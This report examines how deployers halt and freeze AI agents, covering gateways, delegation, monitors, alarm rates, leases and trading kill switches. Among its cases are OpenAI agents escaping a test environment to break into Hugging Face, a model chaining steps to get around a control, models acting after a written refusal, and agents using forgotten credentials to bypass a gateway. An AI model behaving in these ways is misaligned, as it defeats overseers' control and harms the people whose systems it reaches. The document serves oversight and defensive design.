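Tallam places checks at seven points in an agent's loop, from forming a plan to sealing the log. The fifth check happens as a call leaves the system, after which the call can only be undone. Checking the plan would catch problems earliest, but Tallam notes that most current agent programs offer little access at that stage.

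Tallam built only the component that makes decisions. It took less than ten microseconds (millionths of a second) for each one and applied the limits on delegated authority correctly in every trial. Tallam argues for the design's correctness properties but does not formally prove them, and leaves testing the whole system with live agents to future work. A component that tracks plans, sessions and delegation is also harder to keep small enough for the complete analysis that Anderson required.

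### Three routes to one payment

Suppose a firm puts its invoice agent behind a gateway but overlooks two things. A developer left a bank key in a settings file during testing, and the agent is allowed to start sub-agents on another server, where they run under a shared account with direct internet access. The agent's work can then lead to a payment by three routes, and only one passes through the gateway.

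| Route | After a halt of the invoice agent | How to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The payment tool at the gateway | The gateway refuses the payment | No gap |
| The old bank key | The key still works | Revoke the key at the bank and block direct connections |
| A sub-agent on the other server | The sub-agent keeps working | Give it its own identity, send its calls through the gateway and extend the halt to it |

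The other two routes matter even without hostile intent. The agent may try the old key just to finish its task, and a sub-agent that started ten minutes before the halt will keep following its instructions.

Tallam's treatment of delegation helps with the third route. A sub-agent's authority is the overlap between its own permissions and those of everyone above it in the chain. Suppose the employee may read invoices, pay them and send email, the invoice agent may read and pay, and the sub-agent's own account may read and send email. The sub-agent's effective permissions are then

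{read, pay, email} ∩ {read, pay} ∩ {read, email} = {read},

where ∩ means "what the sets have in common". A halt empties the invoice agent's set, and the overlap of an empty set with anything else is empty. The sub-agent therefore loses all its authority at the same moment, provided that the gateway recalculates the overlap for every call. Any credential already issued to the sub-agent keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it.

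To find such gaps, a deployer can start from the effects it wants to control, such as money leaving an account, because a list of the agent's official tools would omit the forgotten key. For each effect, the deployer finds out which credentials are accepted by the service that carries it out, and from which networks, then traces who or what holds them. The bank can supply a list of active keys. The deployer can also compare the bank statement with the gateway's log, since an automated payment with no log entry must have taken another route. If the deployer just moved the existing bank key into the gateway, other copies would still work, so the gateway needs a new key and the bank has to cancel the old one.

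Even a careful inventory may find routes that remain unchecked. Son listed 59 paths from agents to the rest of Anima OS, an experimental operating system with the gateway in its kernel. All 20 tools and every function with side effects in the main sandbox passed through the gateway, but six of the 21 system calls available to another class of programs reached protected resources without a check. Son withdrew an earlier claim of complete coverage of 123 paths in favor of the new count.

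New tools and accounts can reopen gaps after the inventory is complete. Kodathala offers a program that checks for leftover built-in tools, a network configuration that blocks other outgoing traffic, and a credential store on the gateway's side. The deployer would have to repeat the check whenever the agent's tools or permissions change.

### Administrators, faults and attackers

An enforcement layer that the agent cannot bypass can still fail in other ways. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson notes that nobody can guarantee the mechanism's integrity if someone can alter it, whether by program or by hand. Administrators must be able to change the layer to maintain it, so anyone who obtains an administrator's access can change it too. Kodathala accepts that an attacker who takes over the gateway's host defeats the design. Son and Tallam likewise exclude attacks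 on the kernel and on the reasoning plane from the threats they address.

The malware known as Triton, found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, was used in an attack of this kind. The plant's safety controllers were separate from its ordinary control system, but the attackers gained access to a workstation that engineers used to program them and tried to install their own code from there. The intrusion was discovered because some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down. Failing closed protected the plant that time, but a more careful attacker might have left the controllers appearing to work but unable to respond to an emergency.

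A firm can limit this risk through separation of duties, so that no single person can both weaken the layer and conceal the change. Narasimha gives control of agents' cloud permissions to the team that runs the underlying platform, so an agent cannot gain more access by editing its own settings. But in Kodathala's gateway, one administrator role issues access tokens, sets policy and exports the audit records. A deployer would do better to split that role. For the invoice agent, the finance team could run the agent while the platform team runs the gateway. A second person could approve any loosening of the rules, and auditors could receive a copy of the log.

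Separation of duties has to apply to agents as well as people. A firm might well give an agent the job of maintaining its servers, including the one that hosts the gateway. That agent would then administer its own enforcement layer, and so would any other agent that could give it instructions. An outside supplier that maintains the gateway has similar power, which is why Anderson wanted cleared staff to write the security functions in a secure environment.

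Faults in the layer's own software are another reason to keep it small. Kleidermacher and Wolf cite a 2008 attack on Xen, a program that runs several virtual computers on one machine. The attack exploited a flaw in an optional component meant to improve security. Son's kernel, at about 194,000 lines of code, probably has more instructions than the GCOS III supervisor, which Anderson considered too large to verify.

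The layer may also work as designed and still make the wrong decision. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested an external layer for robots in 1,000 simulated trials. The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorized actions, but when conditions changed during a task, it still allowed unsafe continuation in 22.2% of cases, down from 100%.

A language model can catch harmful requests that fixed rules miss. When Son removed the model's check from the gateway, the gateway's score on a benchmark of 101 tool requests fell from 0.789 to 0.357, on a scale where 1 means no missed dangers and no false alarms. But nobody can test a language model completely in Anderson's sense, and a cleverly worded request may mislead it. In *AgentBouncer*, a model decides on any request that the fixed rules do not cover, so it can allow actions as well as refuse them. A more cautious design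 would leave halts and spending limits to conventional software and let the model refuse additional requests but never overrule a refusal.

### Delay and outages

Conventional checks take very little time. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, and the conventional checks in Son's gateway took about 0.011 milliseconds. Tallam puts a typical agent action at 100 milliseconds to several seconds, so few users would notice such short checks. Son's gateway also uses a language model, and with it a decision took about 358 milliseconds on one of the systems tested. For a task with 200 tool calls, the conventional checks would add a few milliseconds in total, while the model would add more than a minute, so a deployer could reserve the model for riskier calls. A gateway on another machine also adds a network round trip to each call.

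Outages are a more serious objection. If every action must pass through a gateway that fails closed, an outage stops every agent behind it. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Letting agents continue without checks during an outage would avoid the interruption, but anyone able to overload the gateway could then switch off the controls. Son chose to deny every tool call when the language model is unavailable, and Narasimha's backup rules also block a change if the system cannot evaluate them.

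The usual remedy for gateway outages is to run several copies of the gateway. If two copies fail independently and either can do the work, both are down at once for less than three seconds a month. Real copies are not fully independent, because they run the same software and read the same rules and halt flags. Kodathala's copies also need a shared record of used random numbers, or an attacker could replay an old message to a different copy. Adding a second layer of checks lowers availability, because both layers must work before an action can proceed. Two layers that each work 99.9% of the time would block actions for about 86 minutes a month.

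For the invoice agent, an hour's delay is worth accepting to keep control over payments. An agent that operates running equipment may cause harm if its next command does not arrive, so its deployer has to decide in advance what the equipment does when the gateway is down. Operators also need a way to stop an agent without going through the gateway, such as a direct line to the bank to cancel the key.

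## What triggers a halt and how much happens before it takes effect

An enforcement layer starts refusing an agent's calls only after something sets the halt flag. A person can set it, or software can set it automatically when a count or total passes a fixed threshold or when a monitor detects behavior that looks dangerous. The choice of trigger determines which problems lead to a halt and how many actions the agents take before it.

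### People, limits and monitors

A person can act on information that never reaches the agent's logs. If a supplier phones to ask why its money has not arrived, an accounts clerk may discover that the invoice agent paid a forged bill. But people are slow, and the right person is often absent. Perez describes one scenario in which an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, and another in which an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child with no account on the system. A deployer therefore has to let the people most likely to notice trouble halt the agent, even if they don't administer the software.

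A fixed limit is a rule such as "no more than $20,000 in payments a day". Narasimha proposes three kinds for agents that manage servers: a cap on spending, a cap on the rate of actions, and a circuit breaker, which cuts an agent off after repeated failures. They are meant to stop runaway loops, such as an agent repeatedly restarting a program that keeps failing. Conventional software can enforce a limit just by counting, and the limit bounds the loss in advance. With a $20,000 cap, the invoice agent cannot pay out more than that in a day, however long anyone takes to notice a problem.

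The same agent can pay $4,200 to a forger without coming near the cap. Together, 200 agents with a daily cap of $20,000 each can pay out $4 million a day, so the firm also needs a shared cap. Anything that raises the count can trigger the halt, including a busy month-end or an outsider who sends the firm many invoices. Narasimha reports no measurements that would help a deployer choose the level.

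An automated monitor judges what an agent is doing. It may apply simple rules, or it may be another language model that reads the agent's tool calls and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Such a monitor can flag a suspicious payment at any hour, even if the payment is below every limit. However, it covers only the agents that someone has connected it to. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also points to research, including work at Anthropic, showing that a chain of thought does not always reflect a model's actual goals. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told the magazine that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in the chain of thought.

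A lack of alarms is weak evidence of safety for another reason. Perez, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, notes that a more capable system may misbehave only in ways that nobody would detect, so alarms could become rarer while the risk rises. Outsiders may also be able to set off a monitor on purpose, for example by hiding suspicious instructions in an invoice to get the agent halted.

### Counting the actions before a stop

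Agents keep working until a halt takes effect. The number of actions they take in that time is

actions before the stop = action rate × (detection time + decision time + propagation time) + in-flight actions.

Detection time runs from the first harmful action until someone or something notices it. Decision time is how long it then takes to order the halt, and propagation time is how long the order takes to reach every agent.

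Suppose a firm runs 200 agents that each take 3 actions a minute, or 600 a minute together. A monitor detects a problem after 2 minutes, a manager takes 30 minutes to decide, and the halt takes another 5 minutes to reach all the agents. In those 37 minutes, the agents take 600 × 37 = 22,200 actions, not counting any still in progress when the halt takes effect. The firm could try to speed up any of the three stages.

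| Arrangement | Actions before the stop |
|---|---|
| Detection 2 minutes, decision 30, propagation 5 | 22,200 |
| Detection in 10 seconds, the rest unchanged | 21,100 |
| Propagation in 5 seconds, the rest unchanged | 19,250 |
| Automatic hold that takes effect 5 seconds after detection | 1,250 |

The agents take 18,000 of the 22,200 actions during the half hour the manager spends deciding, so faster detection or propagation alone makes little difference. With an automatic hold, the enforcement layer suspends the agents before the manager decides, so they take no actions during that half hour.

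The number of in-flight actions is roughly the action rate multiplied by the average time an action takes to finish. If that average is 10 seconds, about 100 of the firm's actions are in flight at once. Slow actions add more to the total. If one action in a hundred is a bank payment that takes an hour, about 360 payments are in flight, and a halt at the gateway does not recall them.

The formula counts every action, and most of them may be harmless. If only one of the 200 agents has gone wrong, it takes 111 actions in the 37 minutes, although a single one could do all the damage. The formula also assumes a steady rate, so it underestimates the total when agents start sub-agents. A rate limit of one action per agent per minute would reduce the total from 22,200 to 7,400, and it takes effect before anyone has noticed a problem.

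### Drift that no single step reveals

Detection is especially slow when an agent's steps are harmful only as a sequence, the problem that Tallam's reasoning plane addresses. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) calls this pattern safety drift and proposes a monitor that predicts it. In the paper's example, someone asks an agent to summarize customer feedback for a team, and the summary it emails also contains raw customer data.

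The monitor keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two entries can only rise, because an agent cannot undo having read a password, for example. Fixed rules map the record to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated how agents move between these levels by running an agent on 40 simulated tasks, for 357 runs in all. From the mild level, 13% of next steps led to a violation. They raised the matrix of one-step probabilities to the fifth power to get the chance of a violation within five steps, and the monitor intervenes when that chance passes a threshold. In communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, while in system administration and debugging the chance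 stayed below 5% at every level.

The comparison with other monitors used 72 runs held back for testing, of which 38 contained a violation.

| Monitor | Violations caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model also shown the three latest steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

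SafetyDrift's lead may come mostly from knowing what type of task the agent is doing. Every communication run and 80% of the data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 3% to 4% of the technical runs. A monitor that ignored the steps and flagged every communication and data-handling run would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full set (96.8%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%), almost the same as SafetyDrift. The labels are also uncertain, because the method records that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data but does not check what the email said. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that some "violations" may have been harmless messages. A monitor clearly needs the history of a session to catch this kind of leak, but the experiment does not show how much the history improves prediction.

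SafetyDrift raised the alarm an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, or about 74 seconds for an agent that takes 3 actions a minute. That is ample time for an automatic hold, but a manager who needs half an hour would be far too late.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses the same term for a different failure. Several models in its tests refused a malicious request in writing but began to carry it out in later steps, because the program did not treat the refusal as the end of the task. A monitor that took the written refusal as a sign of safety would miss this. A deployer could instead make a refusal the trigger for the enforcement layer to hold the session until someone has looked at it.

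### Why most alarms are false

If harmful sessions are rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a deployer's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It raises 9 real alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. If each alarm takes 10 minutes to check, the day's alarms take about 85 hours, which is full-time work for eleven people.

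Catching the tenth harmful session would add one real alarm, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would remove 450 false ones. About 15% of the remaining alarms would then be real. SafetyDrift's false-alarm rate of 11.8% would produce about 11,800 false alarms a day for this deployer. That rate looks tolerable in the experiment only because more than half of the test runs contained a violation.

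A second check can remove many false alarms before they reach a person. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a system for the company's research. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

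In the example of 509 alarms, suppose the second check forwards 90% of the real alarms and clears 95% of the false ones. About 33 alarms remain, and 8 of them are real. This improvement assumes that the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes, which is doubtful if both rely on similar models. Adding the second check also means that the system misses about one more harmful session a day.

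### Pausing on weaker evidence

Whether an alarm that is probably false should stop an agent depends on what the stop costs. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, H the harm that stopping would prevent, and C the cost of stopping a harmless session. Stopping is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + H).

Suppose a harmful session does $50,000 of damage if it continues. Pausing a harmless session while someone checks it costs $20 in delay and staff time, so a pause is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 0.04% chance of being real. Shutting the session down and losing its work costs $5,000, which raises the threshold to about 9%. The monitor's alarms are real 1.8% of the time, enough to justify a pause but not a shutdown. Pausing on every alarm costs about $10,000 a day in false alarms and can prevent $450,000 of damage. Shutting down on every alarm would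 cost $2.5 million a day in false alarms. A shutdown becomes worthwhile if a reviewer then finds evidence that raises the probability above 9%.

The figures change if a pause is disruptive or hard to reverse. Pausing an agent that controls running equipment or is halfway through a transaction may itself do damage. The benefit also depends on the reviewer recognizing the 9 real alarms among 500 false ones.

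OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work for very long periods, that sometimes took steps that each looked acceptable but together got around a control. OpenAI suspended access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole session. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false.

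OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It published no detection or false-alarm rates. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt less often. Because the user decides whether to resume, false alarms are quick to clear, but the user may resume too readily because they want the task finished.

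### The Hugging Face incident and the thirty-minute rule

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) give dates that show how the time was spent during the incident.

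| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | After an outage of the affected service, OpenAI opens a security incident and later rebuilds the service |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation |
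| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion |
| July 23 | OpenAI staff report that they have shut down all work involving that family of models |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version, which had little traffic |

Most of the delay was in detection. The alert came eight days after the break-in and more than seven weeks after the first signs. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation the same day it received the alert, so a faster halt would have achieved little without an earlier trigger. Reaching every copy of the models took another ten days, although OpenAI had stopped the evaluation long before then.

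People had seen some of the warning signs, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chains of thought, but it was not running them on these evaluations. According to OpenAI, the system it has since deployed would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved the monitors for its investigation using what it knew about the incident. The page would also have helped only if the people who received it understood its importance.

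OpenAI announced a new response procedure in August. It has two separate time limits:

1. After the monitoring system surfaces concerning activity, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes.
2. The most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

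Under the second limit, an unresolved alert is enough to trigger a pause, and staff do not have to prove that something is wrong. The monitoring covers all training by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards a model for successful attempts) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the more capable Astra models, it covers any use with tools.

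An hour can still pass between the monitor's first finding and a pause. At the firm with 200 agents, the agents would take 36,000 actions in that hour, not counting any taken during detection or propagation. The procedure is better suited to harm that builds up over days, as it did in July, than to an invoice agent that could empty an account in minutes. If the alert triggered an automatic hold, the staff could take the same half hour while the agents were stopped.

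OpenAI plans to automate more of the response. The technical report describes work on infrastructure that would terminate an evaluation if the paged staff do not respond quickly. Another tool would find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task. OpenAI's stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". By the reasoning above, an automatic shutdown needs a considerably more accurate monitor than an automatic pause. The procedure applies to OpenAI's own research, so a firm that deploys an agent needs its own rule.

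### Stops that nobody used

OpenAI's rule still relies on someone to order the pause, and people can fail to use a stop even when it is within reach. The man who died after the escalator accident at Davis station fell shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026. His clothing caught in the steps, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to the press reports that Perez cites, two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21.

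Such neglect is probably unusual. Perez also cites research on security-camera footage of public conflicts, which found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten cases. Even at Davis station, two people tried to help, but they did not use the button. A deployer therefore cannot assume that staff who notice a misbehaving agent will think of the halt control. Some may argue with the agent in the chat window instead.

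Pilots are trained to abandon an unstable landing approach, such as one that is too fast or too high near the runway, and an explicit rule tells them to climb away for another attempt, which is called a go-around. Perez reports that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. Pilots who have continued such approaches and landed safely may come to see the rule as overcautious. Staff who clear more than fifty false alarms for every real one could easily come to see their monitor the same way.

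OpenAI's requirement to pause after 30 minutes resembles the go-around rule, because someone has to carry out an inconvenient stop when continuing may seem harmless. A deployer can avoid relying on a person to stop the agents by building the time limit into the enforcement layer. The alert would start a timer, and the layer would halt the agents when time ran out unless an authorized person had signed a clearance. For agents that can do serious damage within minutes, the layer would hold them as soon as the alert came in and release them only on a signed clearance.

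A timer cannot help with a problem that only a person has noticed. Escalator law offers a useful model for these cases. It lets anyone present press the stop button, even though an unwarranted stop can injure riders, and penalizes misuse afterward. A firm could likewise let any employee who works with the invoice agent pause it without asking first. The employee would give a reason afterward, and the firm would accept honest mistakes so that people are willing to use the control.

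## How a global freeze stops every agent at once

Pausing the invoice agent leaves the firm's other agents running. If a bad update or a stolen administrator account has affected all of them, the firm needs one command that stops the whole fleet, including agents the person issuing the command doesn't know about. That person has to specify which agents the freeze covers and what they may still do. The command then has to reach every point where an agent can act.

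### Scopes and modes

A stop can cover a single request, such as one payment; a session, which is everything an agent does on one task; or one agent and all its sessions. A firm that runs agents for its customers also needs a way to stop every agent on one customer's account. The widest stop a deployer can make covers its whole fleet.

To stop only part of the fleet, the enforcement layer needs each action to be labeled with its session, agent and account. A cautious design would block actions without these labels whenever any stop is active.

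Stops with a narrow scope are difficult when agents share resources. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a remote worker program that acts under permissions from two separate sources. If one source withdraws its permission, shutting the worker down would interrupt valid work for the other, but leaving it running might let the stopped work continue under the other source's authority. In their design, the worker may continue only the work that the remaining source fully authorizes by itself. A global freeze avoids the problem by withdrawing every permission at once.

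The mode of a freeze determines what the agents may still do.

| Mode | What the invoice agent can still do | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| No new runs | Finish the invoices it has started | A doubtful update, with no sign of harm yet |
| Non-critical work paused | Pay bills due today, but not sort old receipts | Staff can supervise only a few agents |
| Read-only | Open invoices, but not pay or send email | Agents are making wrong changes |
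| Everything blocked | Nothing, including requests to the model | An attacker may control the agents, or data is leaking |

An agent in read-only mode can still leak data if it can open any web page, because it can put the data in the address it requests. The mode should therefore allow reading only from the firm's own systems. Someone also has to decide before an emergency which tools only read and which work is critical. Most teams will probably want their own agent on the critical list, and a long list would defeat the purpose of the freeze.

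### From the command to the last confirmation

Suppose an engineer at the firm with 200 agents orders a fleet-wide freeze at 2 a.m. The order goes to a control service, which first checks the engineer's signature and authority. Each command also carries a serial number, so an attacker cannot record an old "resume" command and reuse it. The control service keeps the halt flags and passes them to the enforcement points, which are the gateways and monitors that can refuse an action.

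The control service then writes the freeze to permanent storage before announcing it. Zhu and Wang do this with numbered periods of authority called epochs. Every permission carries the number of the epoch in which the service issued it. If the freeze moves the system from epoch 7 to epoch 8, the service issues nothing more under epoch 7, and an enforcement point can recognize an epoch 7 permission as out of date even if it arrives hours later. If the service crashes and restarts, it reads the new number from storage, so the freeze stays in effect.

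Next, the service sends the new epoch to the enforcement points, and each point starts rejecting actions under the old epoch. Zhu and Wang call this local barrier a fence. The fences take effect at slightly different times, so some actions will get through after the freeze begins. Each point records what it accepted before its fence took effect, so the firm has an exact list to investigate.

The fences are essential for stopping actions that are already scheduled. In Zhu and Wang's tests, such an action still went through in two runs that only sent a cancellation and one that only changed the epoch. It was blocked in the runs that added a fence, in one where the system restarted, and in one where an outdated process tried to act. The suite has 17 scripted cases and uses no real outside services, so it tests the design's logic but not its speed or reliability across a real fleet.

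The firm also cancels the agents' credentials at the services that accept them, in case an agent has a route around the fences. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal and technical framework for agents, treats revocation as a "legal kill switch" because cancelling one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. Zhu and Wang are more cautious, because a token may already have been used to create another token or to set up a job that no longer checks the token when it runs. Revocation could plausibly reach every derived credential only if every service has agreed to check the whole chain of authority, which an agent's bank or email provider may not have done.

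Each enforcement point then sends back a signed confirmation. Several more familiar signals are poor substitutes:

- An acknowledged cancellation means only that a service received the request.
- The end of a process means that one program has stopped, although its queued jobs may remain.
- A successful revocation means that the issuer will refuse one token.

Confirmations from every point can all be accurate and still miss an item in transit. For example, a second gateway may report an empty queue just before the invoice gateway sends it a payment, and the invoice gateway may then report that it has nothing left to send. Zhu and Wang's design therefore matches every item one point has sent with a receipt from the point it went to.

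The check has three possible results: stopped, not stopped and indeterminate. A missing confirmation makes the result indeterminate, and waiting longer does not change it to "stopped". Missing confirmations will be common in a large fleet. If each of 1,000 enforcement points independently has a 99.9% chance of confirming, the chance that all of them confirm is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

The last step is to find whatever has not confirmed the freeze. Staff can compare the confirmations with the register of agents, then check cloud bills and network logs for unregistered programs, because Zhu and Wang's guarantee covers only registered systems. Zhu and Wang also prove that a service can never count as confirmed if it offers no way to query, block or expire its pending work. The firm has to assume that an agent using such a service is still active, and cut the agent's network connection or phone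 the service's operator.

### Stop messages and expiring permission

The freeze described so far depends on messages from the control service, which arrive quickly when the network works. TechTarget advises builders to use instant messaging systems such as Redis pub/sub, because having each agent check periodically for a stop order is slower. But Redis does not store these messages, so a gateway that is offline when the freeze message is sent never receives it. A new copy of an agent started afterward also misses the message, and can detect the freeze only by reading the stored flag before it acts.

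A stop message addressed to the agent is even weaker. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) proposes a standard halt notice that a database or server attaches to its next reply. An agent that follows the standard must stop even if its task is unfinished. The agent receives the notice only if it makes another call to that database or server, and the notice works only if the model complies.

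The alternative is a lease, a permission that expires unless the control service renews it. The service does not have to reach an agent to stop it. It just stops renewing, and the enforcement point refuses the agent's actions once the lease runs out. For an agent that has lost contact with the control service,

time it keeps its authority ≤ lease length + clock error.

The clock error matters because the control service sets the expiry time by its own clock and the enforcement point checks it against a different one. If the second clock is two seconds behind the first, the enforcement point accepts a 60-second lease for 62 seconds. A lease defined as "60 seconds after receipt" would be worse, because any delay in delivery would extend it. The limit does not cover actions already under way.

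Shorter leases stop agents sooner but need more renewals. With 10,000 agents on 60-second leases, the control service handles about 167 renewals a second (10,000 ÷ 60). The table assumes that each agent takes 3 actions a minute and that the clocks differ by one second. It also assumes the worst case, in which every agent renewed its lease just before the freeze.

| Lease length | Renewals per second | Most actions after the freeze |
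|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 60 seconds | 167 | 30,500 |
| 10 minutes | 17 | 300,500 |
| 1 day | 0.12 | 43.2 million |

An agent should renew its lease well before it expires. Renewing a 60-second lease every 30 seconds doubles the load to 333 renewals a second, but it gives the agent 30 seconds to retry if an attempt fails.

A deployer can use both methods. The stop message halts most of the fleet within about a second, and the leases limit what the unreachable agents can do. The enforcement point, not the agent, has to check the lease.

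### Failing closed and failing open

Leases make the whole fleet depend on the control service. If the service works 99.9% of the time and the system fails closed, each agent is idle for up to 0.001 × 8,760 hours, or about 8.8 hours a year, which adds up to nearly 88,000 agent-hours for a fleet of 10,000. The actual loss depends on how long each outage lasts. If the outages were 20-second interruptions and the agents renewed every 30 seconds, retrying promptly after a failure, none of them would stop. A single 8.8-hour outage would idle them for almost all of that time.

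Recovery also takes time. After a long outage, every lease has expired, and 10,000 agents request new ones at once. A control service that can handle 200 requests a second needs at least 50 seconds to serve them all, and longer if agents keep repeating their requests. Making each agent wait a random interval before it retries spreads the load.

If the system fails open, the agents keep working through an outage, but nobody can freeze them until it ends. If each idle agent costs the firm $5 an hour, failing closed costs about $438,000 a year. Suppose the firm needs one global freeze a year, and outages and emergencies are unrelated. The freeze then has a 0.1% chance of falling during an outage, so failing closed is worth its cost only if a missed freeze would do more than $438 million of damage.

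Outages and emergencies are probably related, because an attacker may cause the outage and runaway agents can overload the network. If a freeze has a 20% chance of coinciding with an outage, the break-even damage drops to about $2.2 million. Much of the disagreement over failing closed is about this probability, which few firms will have the data to estimate.

Failing closed creates a different risk, because anyone able to take the control service offline can idle every agent the firm has. That may be all a competitor or an extortionist wants. Idling the agents can also cause physical harm if they run equipment that needs regular commands. TechTarget suggests switching agents to a "locked, blocked or limited" mode when they lose the connection, so a firm could block some types of action and allow others. During an outage, the invoice agent could keep reading invoices and drafting payments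 while the gateway blocked all payments from being sent. The drafted payments could go out when the service returned.

### Kill functions in electronic trading

Financial regulators have required emergency stops for fast automated systems for years. Under Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at trading venues. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

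The requirement to trace orders makes narrow stops possible. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a manual for trading software, describes a page built for the EU rule. Staff can use the page to cancel orders by customer, account, trader or algorithm, among other categories. These categories resemble the scopes a deployer needs for agents.

The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm with several trading systems to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all its orders, or any subset, immediately. A deployer whose agents run on products from several vendors could aim for the same standard. It would need one person who can decide to stop the agents, and a procedure for carrying out that decision on every vendor's console.

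Trading venues provide a second layer. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, a companion regulation reproduced by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, requires venues to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks and is technically unable to do so itself. Venues must also be able to cancel erroneous duplicates. The nearest equivalent for the invoice agent is an arrangement with the bank to block the agent's payments if the firm's own gateway fails.

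The US market access rule of 2010 requires automatic checks before orders reach the market. According to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, brokers' controls must address erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits. Knight Capital, a large US broker, was the first firm charged under the rule.

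### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

In late July 2012 Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. According to *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a finance blog post that quotes the regulator's findings, a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A change in 2005 had also separated Power Peg from the counter that signaled when an order was complete.

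When the market opened on August 1, customer orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started the old function, which sent orders without stopping. The SEC (2013) found that Knight sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight bought and sold more than 397 million shares and eventually lost over $460 million, about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

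An internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to repair the router while it was trading. SiliconANGLE (2013) reports that they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which caused more orders to activate Power Peg. They seem to have assumed, reasonably, that the latest change was the cause.

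Stopping all orders at the exit would not have required knowing which server was at fault. The SEC charged Knight with lacking adequate controls at that point, such as comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight also did not automatically link the account that was filling with unwanted shares to its limits on total exposure, and it gave staff too little written guidance for emergencies. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

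A function that only cancels unexecuted orders, as in the EU rule, would have given Knight only limited help, because most of the damage came from orders that had already gone through. By the time it stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. A freeze for agents likewise has to block new actions as well as cancel pending ones.

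Despite the rules, trading firms are not uniformly good at this. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined firms' compliance with the UK version of the EU requirements. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that the review covered ten firms and that compliance varied widely, with weaknesses in testing and in deploying new code, where Knight had failed thirteen years earlier.

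### Market-wide circuit breakers

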